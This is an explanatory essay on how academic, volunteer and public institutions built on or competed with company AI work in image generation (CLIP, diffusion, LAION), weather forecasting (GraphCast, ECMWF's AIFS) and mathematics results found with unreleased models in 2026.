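The number τ starts at 0.07, and training adjusts it. With only three captions, an image might have a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.20 and 0.10 to the others. CLIP then gives the right caption a probability of 77%, and the error is −ln 0.77, or 0.26. It also scores the images for each caption in the same way. Training raises the similarity of true pairs and lowers that of mismatched pairs.

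CLIP can sort photographs into categories without any labelled examples, by comparing each one with phrases such as "a photo of a dog". It was right 76.2% of the time on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition, compared with 11.5% for the best earlier attempt of this kind.

Radford and his colleagues call CLIP a simplified version of ConVIRT, a method that Stanford researchers had developed for medical images. ConVIRT and two similar projects had used between 100,000 and 200,000 images, while OpenAI used 400 million. OpenAI also found that training the model to match whole captions to images was about 12 times as efficient as training it to predict captions word for word, which its researchers had tried first. OpenAI's main contribution was therefore to find a version of an academic idea that worked at a much larger scale.

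### Making pictures by removing noise

For DALL-E 2, announced in April 2022, OpenAI replaced token prediction with diffusion, a method developed at universities that DeepMind later used in AlphaFold 3. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015), Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley took the idea from statistical physics. They added random noise to data in many small steps until no structure remained, then trained a network to reverse the steps. Small steps make the problem manageable because the reverse of each one is approximately a bell curve, so the network needs to estimate only its centre and width. The team tested the method on handwritten digits and other small images.

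Five years later, Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, showed at Berkeley that diffusion could produce high-quality pictures. They used 1,000 steps, but a shortcut lets them create any step's noisy image directly:

noisy image = √a × original + √(1 − a) × noise

The value of a falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With their settings, the original image has a weight of 0.95 and the noise 0.32 at step 100. By step 500, the weights are 0.28 and 0.96. The network receives the noisy image and the step number and predicts the noise. Its error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each of 1,000 steps. It also adds a small amount of fresh noise at every step but the last.

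This simple error measure worked much better than the more complete one the theory suggested. On a set of small photographs, it lowered the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 13.5 to 3.2. The project was done at a university but used TPU chips provided by Google.

In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) combined diffusion with CLIP. Their first network, with a billion parameters, takes a caption and produces a list of numbers that CLIP might assign to a matching image. A diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters turns that list into an image of 64 × 64 pixels. Two more diffusion models, with 700 million and 300 million parameters, enlarge the image to 256 × 256 and then 1,024 × 1,024. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the system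 as a mixture of CLIP and GLIDE, OpenAI's previous diffusion model, "with a lot of engineering behind it".

DALL-E 2's four networks together have less than half as many parameters as the first DALL-E, yet the FID on MS-COCO improved from about 28 to 10.4. Compared with GLIDE, DALL-E 2 won 70.5% of the judgements on variety, but only 48.9% on realism and 45.3% on matching the caption. It tended to mix up the colours when asked for a red cube on top of a blue cube. The researchers suspected that the numbers CLIP produces don't clearly record which property belongs to which object.

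### What OpenAI released

| Model | Parameters | Captioned images | Released | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (2021) | 12 billion | 250 million | Paper, image compressor | Transformer, data |
| CLIP (2021) | Eight models of different sizes | 400 million | Paper, code, weights (larger models later) | Data |
| DALL-E 2 (2022) | 5.5 billion, plus CLIP | 250 million; about 650 million for its CLIP | Paper, access through OpenAI's services | Weights, data |

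The DALL-E 2 paper doesn't fully describe the model people used. OpenAI trained a separate production version for longer, with a modified design and a larger dataset filtered for safety and visual appeal. Anyone who tested DALL-E 2 through OpenAI's service was therefore testing a model whose details OpenAI had never published.

### Latent diffusion and its arithmetic

Diffusion on pixels was too expensive for most universities. Training a leading model could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100, then a common graphics processor. Most of the data in an image describes details that people barely notice, and a pixel-based model has to process all of it at every step. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), at universities in Munich and Heidelberg, presented a cheaper method four months before the DALL-E 2 paper. They trained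 one network to compress and restore images, and ran the diffusion entirely on the compressed form.

In Stable Diffusion, the best-known model of this type, a colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values (512 × 512 × 3), and its compressed form has 16,384 (64 × 64 × 4), 48 times fewer. Over 50 steps, a pixel-based model would process about 39 million values, while the latent model processes about 0.8 million and then restores the full image once, at the end.

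The measured drop in compute was smaller than the drop in the number of values. In a test of filling in missing parts of photographs, which used milder compression, latent diffusion was at least 2.7 times as fast as the pixel version and gave better images. Shrinking each side of the image by a factor of 4 to 16 worked well, but a factor of 32 removed too much information, and quality soon stopped improving.

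The first DALL-E had also relied on compression. But Rombach and his co-authors pointed out that token prediction needs very strong compression to keep the computation manageable, while diffusion can work with a larger and more faithful grid. Their text-to-image model, with 1.45 billion parameters, reached an FID of 12.6 on MS-COCO, close to GLIDE's 12.2. Without guidance, a technique that exaggerates the caption's influence on each step, the score worsened to 23.3. Ho had developed that version of guidance with Tim Salimans at Google, after leaving Berkeley.

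German public money supported the project, partly through a programme on safe AI for self-driving cars, and the team released its models. The DALL-E 2 paper credits Rombach and colleagues for two of the techniques OpenAI used to train the networks that enlarge its images.

### Volunteers build the missing dataset

The first open imitations of DALL-E were much smaller than the original. Phil Wang wrote DALLE-pytorch, a free version of the code. In July 2021 Boris Dayma and others built DALL-E mini at a Hugging Face event, using TPUs lent by Google. *RenAIssance* (2023), a survey of the field, describes a model with the same design as DALL-E mini. This design keeps DALL-E's two stages but uses BART, a language model from Meta, to predict the tokens, and VQGAN, a compressor from the Heidelberg group, to turn them into a picture.

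Wang's project also helped bring together the volunteers who founded LAION, a non-profit that collects training data. *LAION-400M* (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021) released 400 million image-text pairs because no public dataset was big enough to train a model like CLIP or DALL-E from scratch. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) released 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion had English text. The largest public English dataset from anyone else had about 100 million pairs.

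Collecting so many pairs took little equipment. The volunteers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and looked for images with "alt text", the description a browser shows when a picture doesn't load. They used roughly 300 small rented computers, each of which could check 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes. At that rate, 50 billion links would take four to six months. LAION distributes the links and text, so users have to download the pictures themselves.

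The expensive step was judging whether the text fitted the picture, and OpenAI had already funded that work by developing CLIP, which it released. LAION kept an English pair only if CLIP gave it a similarity of at least 0.28. This threshold and a slightly lower one for other languages removed about 90% of the candidates. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) traces how others used data filtered by OpenAI's CLIP to train an open replacement for it. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset inherits CLIP's flaws and biases. They had to use one of the smaller versions of CLIP because OpenAI hadn't yet released the larger ones.

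### OpenCLIP and the value of secret data

In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues used LAION's data and OpenCLIP, a free training program, to find out how contrastive language-image models improve with size. Most of the computing came from JUWELS Booster, a public supercomputer at Jülich in Germany, and some from Stability AI, a London start-up. The largest runs used up to 1,520 Nvidia A100 chips, so few universities could have managed this reproduction by themselves.

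| Model | Training pairs | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Finding the right MS-COCO image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, L/14 | 400 million, private | 75.5 | 61.1 |
| OpenCLIP, L/14 | 2.3 billion, LAION | 75.2 | 71.1 |
| OpenCLIP, H/14 (larger) | 2.3 billion, LAION | 78.0 | 73.4 |

OpenCLIP nearly matched CLIP at recognising objects and beat it at retrieving images, but needed more than five times as much training data. When trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION, the same design had reached only 72.8% on ImageNet. OpenAI's selection of images was apparently better suited to that test.

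OpenAI's models and OpenCLIP also improved at different rates as compute increased. Cherti and colleagues fitted the error to a power of the compute used, E = βC^α. On ImageNet, α was −0.16 for OpenAI's models and −0.11 for OpenCLIP, so ten times the compute would cut the error by 31% for OpenAI's models and 22% for OpenCLIP. OpenCLIP improved faster at finding MS-COCO images, where the same increase would cut the error by 17%, compared with 11% for OpenAI's models. Cherti and colleagues attribute the difference to the data, because the designs were the same and the training methods similar. Their explanation is plausible, but the OpenAI estimates rest on at most three models, and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect its 400 million pairs to find out what made them better for one task and worse for the other.

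### What academics built on

Stable Diffusion, released in August 2022, combined most of these pieces. It used latent diffusion, three subsets of LAION-5B and computing from Stability AI. Anyone with a good graphics card could run and modify the model. The first version processed captions with the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP. Version 2 replaced that encoder with OpenCLIP, so users no longer needed any part from OpenAI.

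Published work suggests that researchers mostly used what they could download. Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto used latent diffusion to reconstruct what people were looking at from their brain activity, in a study cited by *SDXL* (2023), the paper on a larger successor to Stable Diffusion. *ZeroCap* (2021) combined CLIP with GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, to caption pictures, and notes that its researchers did not have access to GPT-3. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that most replications and extensions of CLIP rely on open datasets, most commonly LAION's.

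Researchers also built on the first DALL-E's design, even without access to the model itself. *Illiterate DALL-E Learns to Compose* (2021) examines whether a similar network can combine objects in new ways without any text, and *StoryDALL-E* (2022) adapts such models to continue an illustrated story. These individual cases can't show how many academics chose each model, but they do show that DALL-E influenced research questions while CLIP and Stable Diffusion supplied many of the tools.

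Diffusion is now used for much more than images. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models in Six Simple Steps* (Turner, Diaconu and colleagues, 2024) lists proteins, new materials and weather forecasts among its uses.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. The group's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* reports that it identified hundreds of known images. LAION withdrew its datasets. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had such images, unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid them. 404 Media also reported that messages on LAION's public chat server showed its leaders had known the dataset could contain such material.

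These images were a tiny fraction of the billions in LAION-5B, but according to Fortune (2023), the Stanford group thought that including them probably made image generators better at producing abusive content. The images also harmed the victims again, and some victims appeared repeatedly. LAION had tried to filter out illegal material automatically and had recommended the dataset for academic research only. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that companies used it in commercial products anyway. It also describes a person who found their medical records through the dataset. A LAION author told them that the website hosting the images was responsible.

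LAION published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It worked with the Internet Watch Foundation, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group to compare its links and image fingerprints with lists of known illegal content, so that nobody had to open the pictures. LAION removed 2,236 links as a result, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). About 5.5 billion pairs remain. Newer projects use the cleaned release as a filter. *MONET* (2026), an open dataset for training image generators, excludes 1.29 million LAION images that were missing from the release's "safe" version.

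The correction doesn't change old copies of the dataset or the models already trained on it. It also misses abuse images that aren't on the lists. For eight months, researchers who wanted to repeat an experiment on LAION-5B had no official copy, so open data can also become unavailable, sometimes for very good reasons. But Thiel could search LAION-5B because it was public, whereas outsiders can't check the 250 million images used to train DALL-E.

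### The end of DALL-E

On 14 November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove DALL-E 2 and its 2023 successor, DALL-E 3, from the API on 12 May 2026. It recommended gpt-image-1 or a smaller version as a replacement, but by the time of its *Deprecation Reminder*, the main recommendation had changed to gpt-image-1.5. Notebookcheck's *DALL-E leaves ChatGPT on August 30* (2026) confirmed that both models had gone from the API in May. It also reported OpenAI's announcement that the DALL-E version of ChatGPT, the last place in ChatGPT to offer DALL-E, would close on 30 August.

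Studies of DALL-E, like those of retired language models, are now hard to check with new experiments. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (2022), Colin Conwell and Tomer Ullman tested whether DALL-E 2 understood relations such as one object being on top of another. They showed its pictures to 169 people, who judged that only about 22% matched the description. The finding remains valid for DALL-E 2 in 2022, but a sceptic who thinks different wording would have helped can no longer test that through OpenAI's API. Results from gpt-image-1 wouldn't settle the question, because it is a different model.

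The first DALL-E was never available for such tests. *Food-500 Cap* (2023), a study of how well AI models handle detailed descriptions of food, notes that its "checkpoint is unavailable". The study instead used two public imitations, alongside Stable Diffusion. The imitations' results reveal little about OpenAI's model, but others can still repeat the Stable Diffusion tests. Runway deleted its official copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 2024, but other users kept sharing theirs.

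### Who set the agenda

DALL-E arguably changed what people thought was worth attempting. Academics had worked on text-to-image generation for years with small datasets, and OpenAI showed what was possible with a few hundred million image-text pairs. LAION's founders named CLIP and DALL-E as the reason for their project. Volunteers probably wouldn't have spent months collecting captions without those two models.

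Universities have the better claim to the method. The Stanford and Berkeley work on diffusion came before the first DALL-E, and OpenAI itself dropped token prediction for diffusion in little more than a year. Latent diffusion, which made an open replacement affordable, also came from universities. (Token prediction has since returned. In 2025 OpenAI described ChatGPT's new image generator as autoregressive, meaning that it again builds a picture piece by piece.)

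Universities were only partly responsible for Stable Diffusion, the open replacement for DALL-E. They designed it, but Stability AI paid for the computing, Google's researchers improved the guidance method, and OpenAI's CLIP filtered the training data and encoded the captions in the first version. CLIP probably helped academic research more than anything else OpenAI made in this field, because researchers could build it into their own systems.

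Rombach, Blattmann and their co-author Patrick Esser also moved into industry and went on to found Black Forest Labs, which releases the weights of some of its image models and sells access to others through an API.

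## Weather forecasting, where a public institution built its own model

The volunteers behind LAION had to collect their own data and find computers. When technology companies took up weather forecasting in 2022, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), a public body, already had both, along with a permanent staff. According to Matthew Chantry's *Modelling and monitoring the Earth System* (2026), it has 23 member states, 12 co-operating states and more than 500 employees. In 2025 ECMWF began issuing forecasts from its own AI model, which it built largely on methods that companies had published.

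### From simulated physics to learned steps

A conventional forecast starts with an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which meteorologists call an analysis. To produce it, ECMWF combines about 60 million observations from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations with a recent short-range forecast, which fills the gaps where there are no observations. A supercomputer then uses the laws of physics to calculate the state of the atmosphere a few minutes later at each point on a global grid, and repeats this until it reaches the last day of the forecast. Finer grids give better forecasts but require much more computation. Halving the distance between grid points requires roughly eight times as much, because there are four times as many columns of air and about twice as many time steps.

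A learned model still needs the analysis but replaces the simulation. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google DeepMind network that takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts its state six hours from now. Each prediction is then used as input for the next, and forty steps make a ten-day forecast. This takes less than a minute on one of Google's TPU chips, while ECMWF's physics model needed about an hour on a supercomputer.

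Each weather state consists of 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for each of 1,038,240 points about 28 km apart at the equator. That makes about 236 million numbers. GraphCast first condenses them onto a coarser mesh of 40,962 points. In each of 16 layers, information passes between mesh points along links, some to close neighbours and some far across the globe. A last layer converts the result back to the full grid as a change from the latest state.

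DeepMind trained GraphCast to minimize the average squared difference between its predictions and the recorded weather. Training began with single steps and was gradually extended to 12 in a row, or three days, so that the network learned to correct for its own errors. Minimizing squared error leads to blurred forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm will drop 20 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal chances. Forecasting 20 mm for one town and none for the other gives a total squared error of either 0 or 800, which averages 400. Forecasting 10 mm for both always gives 200, although it is certain to be wrong about both. GraphCast's forecasts therefore get blurrier the further ahead they go.

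### ERA5 and the company models

The recorded weather came from ERA5, a freely downloadable dataset that ECMWF produces for the European Union's Copernicus programme. ECMWF ran a 2016 version of its physics model over decades of old observations to reconstruct the whole planet's weather hour by hour. *AI for the Earth System* (Chantry, 2025) reports that this took 15 billion of ECMWF's computing units, compared with 180,000 for one physics-based forecast. That is enough computing for about 83,000 forecasts.

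Researchers at ECMWF and elsewhere had explored machine-learned forecasting in 2018, but the first competitive systems came from outside ECMWF. In February 2022 Ryan Keisler published a neural network that rivalled the main American forecast, and Nvidia released FourCastNet, which analyses weather maps as combinations of waves and was the first AI model with a grid as fine as ERA5's. Huawei released Pangu-Weather in November, using a Transformer of the kind developed for images, and DeepMind released GraphCast in December. All three companies trained their models on ERA5 and let outsiders download them.

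DeepMind tested GraphCast against ECMWF's best single forecast on weather from 2018, after its training data ended. The test covered 69 combinations of quantity and height at 20 points in time, from 12 hours to ten days ahead, for a total of 1,380 targets. GraphCast had the lower error on 90.3% of them. Most of the targets where it did worse were in the stratosphere, which had little weight in training. It was significantly better on 99.7% of the 1,180 targets below the two highest levels. Its error was 7–14% lower on the standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns.

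To make the comparison fair, Lam and his colleagues started GraphCast's forecasts only at 6 am and 6 pm, when both systems had three hours of later observations. ERA5's entries for midnight and noon draw on observations from up to nine hours later, which would have given GraphCast an advantage. To check whether blurring explained the result, they also blurred both forecasts by the amount that suited each best, and GraphCast still did better on 88.0% of the targets.

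The test left out rain because ERA5's rainfall data have known biases. It also started GraphCast's forecasts from ERA5 data, which come out several days after the weather they describe, so nobody could have used these forecasts at the time. ECMWF was well placed to test GraphCast with data available when a forecast is made.

### How ECMWF built AIFS

In January 2023 ECMWF had a team of three coordinating its machine learning work, according to Meteorological Technology International's *The growing role of machine learning at ECMWF* (2023). By the end of that year, ECMWF was running the Nvidia, Huawei and DeepMind models daily from its own analyses and publishing the results beside its physics-based forecasts. ECMWF's *How AI models are transforming weather forecasting* also announced free software that let anyone run the three models with a single command, and advertised four posts on a new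 project, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

The first version of AIFS went into experimental use in October 2023, ten months after the GraphCast paper. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) say in *AIFS* that Keisler's network and GraphCast inspired the model's design, and the team also followed DeepMind's training schedule. In early 2024 they replaced the central part of the model with a Transformer and refined the grid from about 110 km to 31 km. After training on ERA5, they fine-tuned the model on ECMWF's more recent operational analyses.

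Training ECMWF's model, AIFS, took about a week on 64 Nvidia A100 chips, or about 450 chip-days. DeepMind's GraphCast had taken four weeks on 32 TPUs, or about 900 chip-days. The chips differ, but a national supercomputer could easily handle either run, and ECMWF's team had time on one, Leonardo in Italy. The AIFS paper has 16 authors, including ECMWF's director-general, and the GraphCast paper has 18.

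On weather from 2022, AIFS had errors about 10% lower than the physics model through most of the lower atmosphere. At longer ranges, its forecasts were as accurate as those the physics model made more than 12 hours later. Forecasting has traditionally gained about one day of lead time per decade, so this is roughly five years' progress. GraphCast, started from the same kind of analyses, scored almost the same as AIFS, and each was ahead for weeks at a time. The comparison supports DeepMind's main result under realistic conditions, and it was made by an organisation with no reason to favour DeepMind.

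AIFS became operational on 25 February 2025, with round-the-clock support. On 1 July ECMWF added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts whose spread shows how uncertain the weather is. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier), the annual evaluation, reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead were 5–15% lower than the physics model's, and its rain forecasts about 10% better. These figures are a better guide to typical performance than the gains of up to 20% that ECMWF (2025) advertised at the first launch.

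### AIFS and the company models in 2026

In October 2025 a committee of ECMWF's member states judged AIFS similar in performance to several other AI models. Google has since moved ahead. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's latest system with the second version of the AIFS ensemble from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The Google system's errors above the surface were about 10% lower on average in the first week of the forecast. It also did better at weather stations that Google had kept out of its training data.

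Google ran this test itself, over six weeks of one summer, and measured the two systems against slightly different versions of ECMWF's analysis. That difference doesn't affect the station results, so the lead is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Against Google's previous model, WeatherNext 2, AIFS was about level on temperature, slightly worse on wind and strong on rain, so ECMWF seems to be about one generation behind Google.

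In May 2026 ECMWF stopped running the company models. Ben Bouallègue, Raoult and Chantry (2026) explain in *Farewell to the external AI models* that an upgrade to the physics model was about to change the analyses that all the AI models start from. In a two-month trial, Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet did about as well as before. GraphCast, Microsoft's Aurora and the existing AIFS got worse, because their makers had fine-tuned them on the old analyses. GraphCast's forecasts, for instance, became too cold over north-eastern Europe and Russia.

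ECMWF retrained AIFS with trial data from the upgraded system. Nobody had retrained the old company models this way, and Google and Nvidia had already moved on to newer ones. Google did include the trial data when it trained WeatherNext 3. In this field a company has to adapt when a public institution changes its system, whereas linguists who use OpenAI's models have to adapt when the company retires one.

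Ben Bouallègue and colleagues also stopped because the German, Canadian and American weather services now supplied their own AI forecasts. A weather service can start from a company's model instead of building one. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) describes adapting DeepMind's model to Canadian data. This is cheaper, but it works only as long as companies keep releasing good model weights.

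### Why ECMWF could catch up

ECMWF benefited from owning ERA5 mainly because no company could withhold the data from it, as OpenAI did with the images used to train DALL-E. Ownership gave ECMWF no exclusive advantage, since its competitors used the same data. Published methods helped as much as owning the data, because companies had already found out which networks worked and ECMWF could start with those.

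The models were also small. GraphCast has 36.7 million parameters, a third as many as BERT-base. This may be partly because there is little weather data to learn from. The 39 years of ERA5 that DeepMind used contain only about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals. Nobody can make new observations of past weather, whereas language companies could increase their training text from billions of words to trillions.

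ECMWF's staff had decades of experience checking forecasts, and they had to produce new ones every six hours whatever the companies did. Unlike a PhD student, a forecasting centre has to maintain its model after the paper is published.

| Condition | Weather | Proteins | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can get the training data | Yes | Yes | Partly; companies keep their selections secret | Only after LAION collected a substitute |
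| Companies published the method | Yes | Yes for AlphaFold 2; pseudocode for AlphaFold 3 | Yes for BERT; no for GPT-4 | Mostly, and universities had invented much of it |
| A public computing centre could train the model | Yes | Yes | Yes for BERT; not the best chatbots | Yes for CLIP and early image models |
| A permanent public team had the job | Yes | No | In a few places, such as Switzerland | No |

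Protein structure prediction was the closest parallel to weather forecasting. University groups reproduced AlphaFold, but no public institution committed to keeping a competing model up to date. EMBL-EBI had permanent staff and long experience with biological data, yet it hosted DeepMind's predictions instead of making its own. It had less reason to compete than a weather centre did, because a good prediction of a protein's shape stays useful for years, while a weather forecast is worthless within days.

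For language models, the main obstacle is the cost of training. The Swiss universities behind Apertus could not match the best closed models even with a national supercomputing centre. Image generation had a lasting shortage of people, since the work relied on volunteers and on university researchers who later left for industry. Public computing programmes such as NAIRR can help with the cost of training, but they do little about the shortage of people.

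### What ECMWF still depends on

AIFS cannot yet replace the physics model, because it was trained on ERA5 and starts every forecast from an analysis that the physics model helps to make. The same is true of the company systems. Lam and colleagues wrote that their approach "should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional weather forecasting methods". The older system therefore still needs funding, which so far has come from the public.

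ECMWF is trying to reduce this dependence. *From observations to forecasts* (2026) presents a prototype that learns only from observations and starts each forecast from the last 30 hours of them, with no analysis. It runs in real time but uses only some of the available instruments. Meanwhile, ECMWF has begun producing ERA6, the successor to ERA5, and expects to publish the first data towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, 2026).

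AIFS also has a coarser grid than the physics model, 31 km against 9 km. It predicts the paths of tropical cyclones better but tends to make them too weak, which Lang and colleagues suggest is partly because cyclones are already too weak in ERA5. A more general worry is that learned models will fail in weather more extreme than anything in their training data. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) found that Google's GenCast missed fewer heat records than ECMWF's physics model, although the comparison probably overstates GenCast's skill.

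ECMWF relies on Nvidia for chips, and Nvidia also makes a competing model, FourCastNet. ECMWF's position on data may weaken too. WeatherNext 3 still uses ECMWF's analyses, but Google also trained it on satellite images, station reports and a new rainfall record that Google made with another AI model. In Google's own checks, that record matched radar and rain gauges better than NASA's widely used one. If private records like this become important for accuracy, ECMWF could lack the data it needs to keep up, as academics did with DALL-E.

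## Mathematics in 2026 and results from unreleased company models

ECMWF could build its own weather model because companies had published their methods. In 2026, AI companies settled famous problems in mathematics with models that few or no outsiders could run, and they published the proofs without the models. Academic mathematicians can check such a proof completely, but they can't repeat the search that found it or find out what data the model was trained on.

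### A counterexample that fits on one line

The easiest result to check came in July 2026. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted on social media during the football World Cup final that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, as Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust; a new golden age in research…for some?*, recounts. The conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if that number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, polynomials can also undo the map, so two different points can never end up in the same place. Alpöge's counterexample sends the point (x, y, z) to the point with these three coordinates:

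- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Readers can confirm by hand in a few minutes that both points have the same image. Mathematicians accepted the result within a day, without needing to use Claude.

### The blowup of the Navier–Stokes equations

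Most proofs are much longer. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and engineers and weather forecasters use them all the time. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether it can "blow up", with the speed somewhere growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer in 2000, when it named the question one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is:

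∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = ν∇²u − ∇p + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity (how much it resists flowing) and f an outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The prize version requires f to be smooth. Without that requirement, one could easily produce blowup by choosing a velocity that becomes infinite and setting f to whatever makes the two sides equal, but f would normally become infinite too. With a smooth f, the other terms have to become enormous and still cancel almost exactly.

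Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had developed a way to combine an infinite series of flows so that the total blew up, even though none of them did by itself. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the simpler Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, but with a force that wasn't smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's result relied heavily on their work.

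OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company finished solving the problem with an internal model that it had been training since 28 August. On 1 September, its researchers heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. They ran many copies of it as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message one another. About 100 agents first settled a question about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and passed the most useful ideas between groups.

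The successful group had about 10,000 agents and produced a proof 88 hours after the start. In the proof, a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin strand, shrinking as it speeds up, so its energy stays finite. GPT-6 Astra, a weaker model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). On 8 September, OpenAI published a written proof and the Lean version but did not release the stronger model.

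The result settles the prize problem as the Clay Institute wrote it. Scientific American noted that many experts had imagined the problem without an outside force, and that some might call the forced version a loophole. In the November post *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao described an AI-assisted proof of blowup without an outside force. The proof was readable but still incomplete.

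### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, a mathematician writes a theorem as an exact statement and then supplies the proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved. One simple theorem is that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, "a is even" means that a = m + m for some whole number m. If b is also even, then b = n + n for some whole number n. The proof gives m + n as the number that makes a + b even, and uses the rules of addition to show that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n). The kernel rejects the proof if it gives a wrong number or leaves out a step.

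The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. If somebody defined "even" to cover every number, Lean would accept a correct proof of something worthless. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, which Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published eight days before the Riemann proof appeared. The first is whether the theorem as written in Lean means the same as the theorem in ordinary language. The others are whether the code runs without errors, whether it really establishes the stated theorem and not a different one, and whether it gets past the kernel only because of a bug. Buzzard added that nobody had yet run the last two tests on many of the 377 results OpenAI had released in October.

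### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function. This function equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever that sum is finite, and mathematicians extend it to almost all other complex numbers s. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann proposed that at every other zero, the real part of s is 1/2. The hypothesis matters because the zeros determine how far the number of primes strays from a standard estimate. If it is true, the error in the estimate for primes below x is less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for x above 2,657. When x is a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million, out of 37.6 billion primes.

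Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, after working on it with Claude. A month earlier, Tao had publicly guessed that people and AI would settle the question together around 2050. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) relays Alpöge's account of the work. He began with an easier version of the setting and steered Claude towards one where he hoped to combine two ideas, and Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. As an Anthropic employee, he also had access to the company's most advanced models and tools.

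He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no paper, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking the code the same day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the possibility that the theorem itself was added as an axiom. Two kernels written independently of Lean's also accepted the full proof. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, but the checkers are separate from Claude Code, and he published the files and commands. The fastest check needed about 50 GB of memory and took under four minutes on a large server.

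The formal statement came from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, not from Alpöge, and specialists had already examined it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two programs had confirmed that it proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version posted on 25 November, less than half a percent of the original length.

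None of these people needed Anthropic's permission, and the proof will still be valid when the model that found it is no longer available. By contrast, nobody can repeat an experiment on a closed language model after the company shuts it down.

### What a checked proof leaves out

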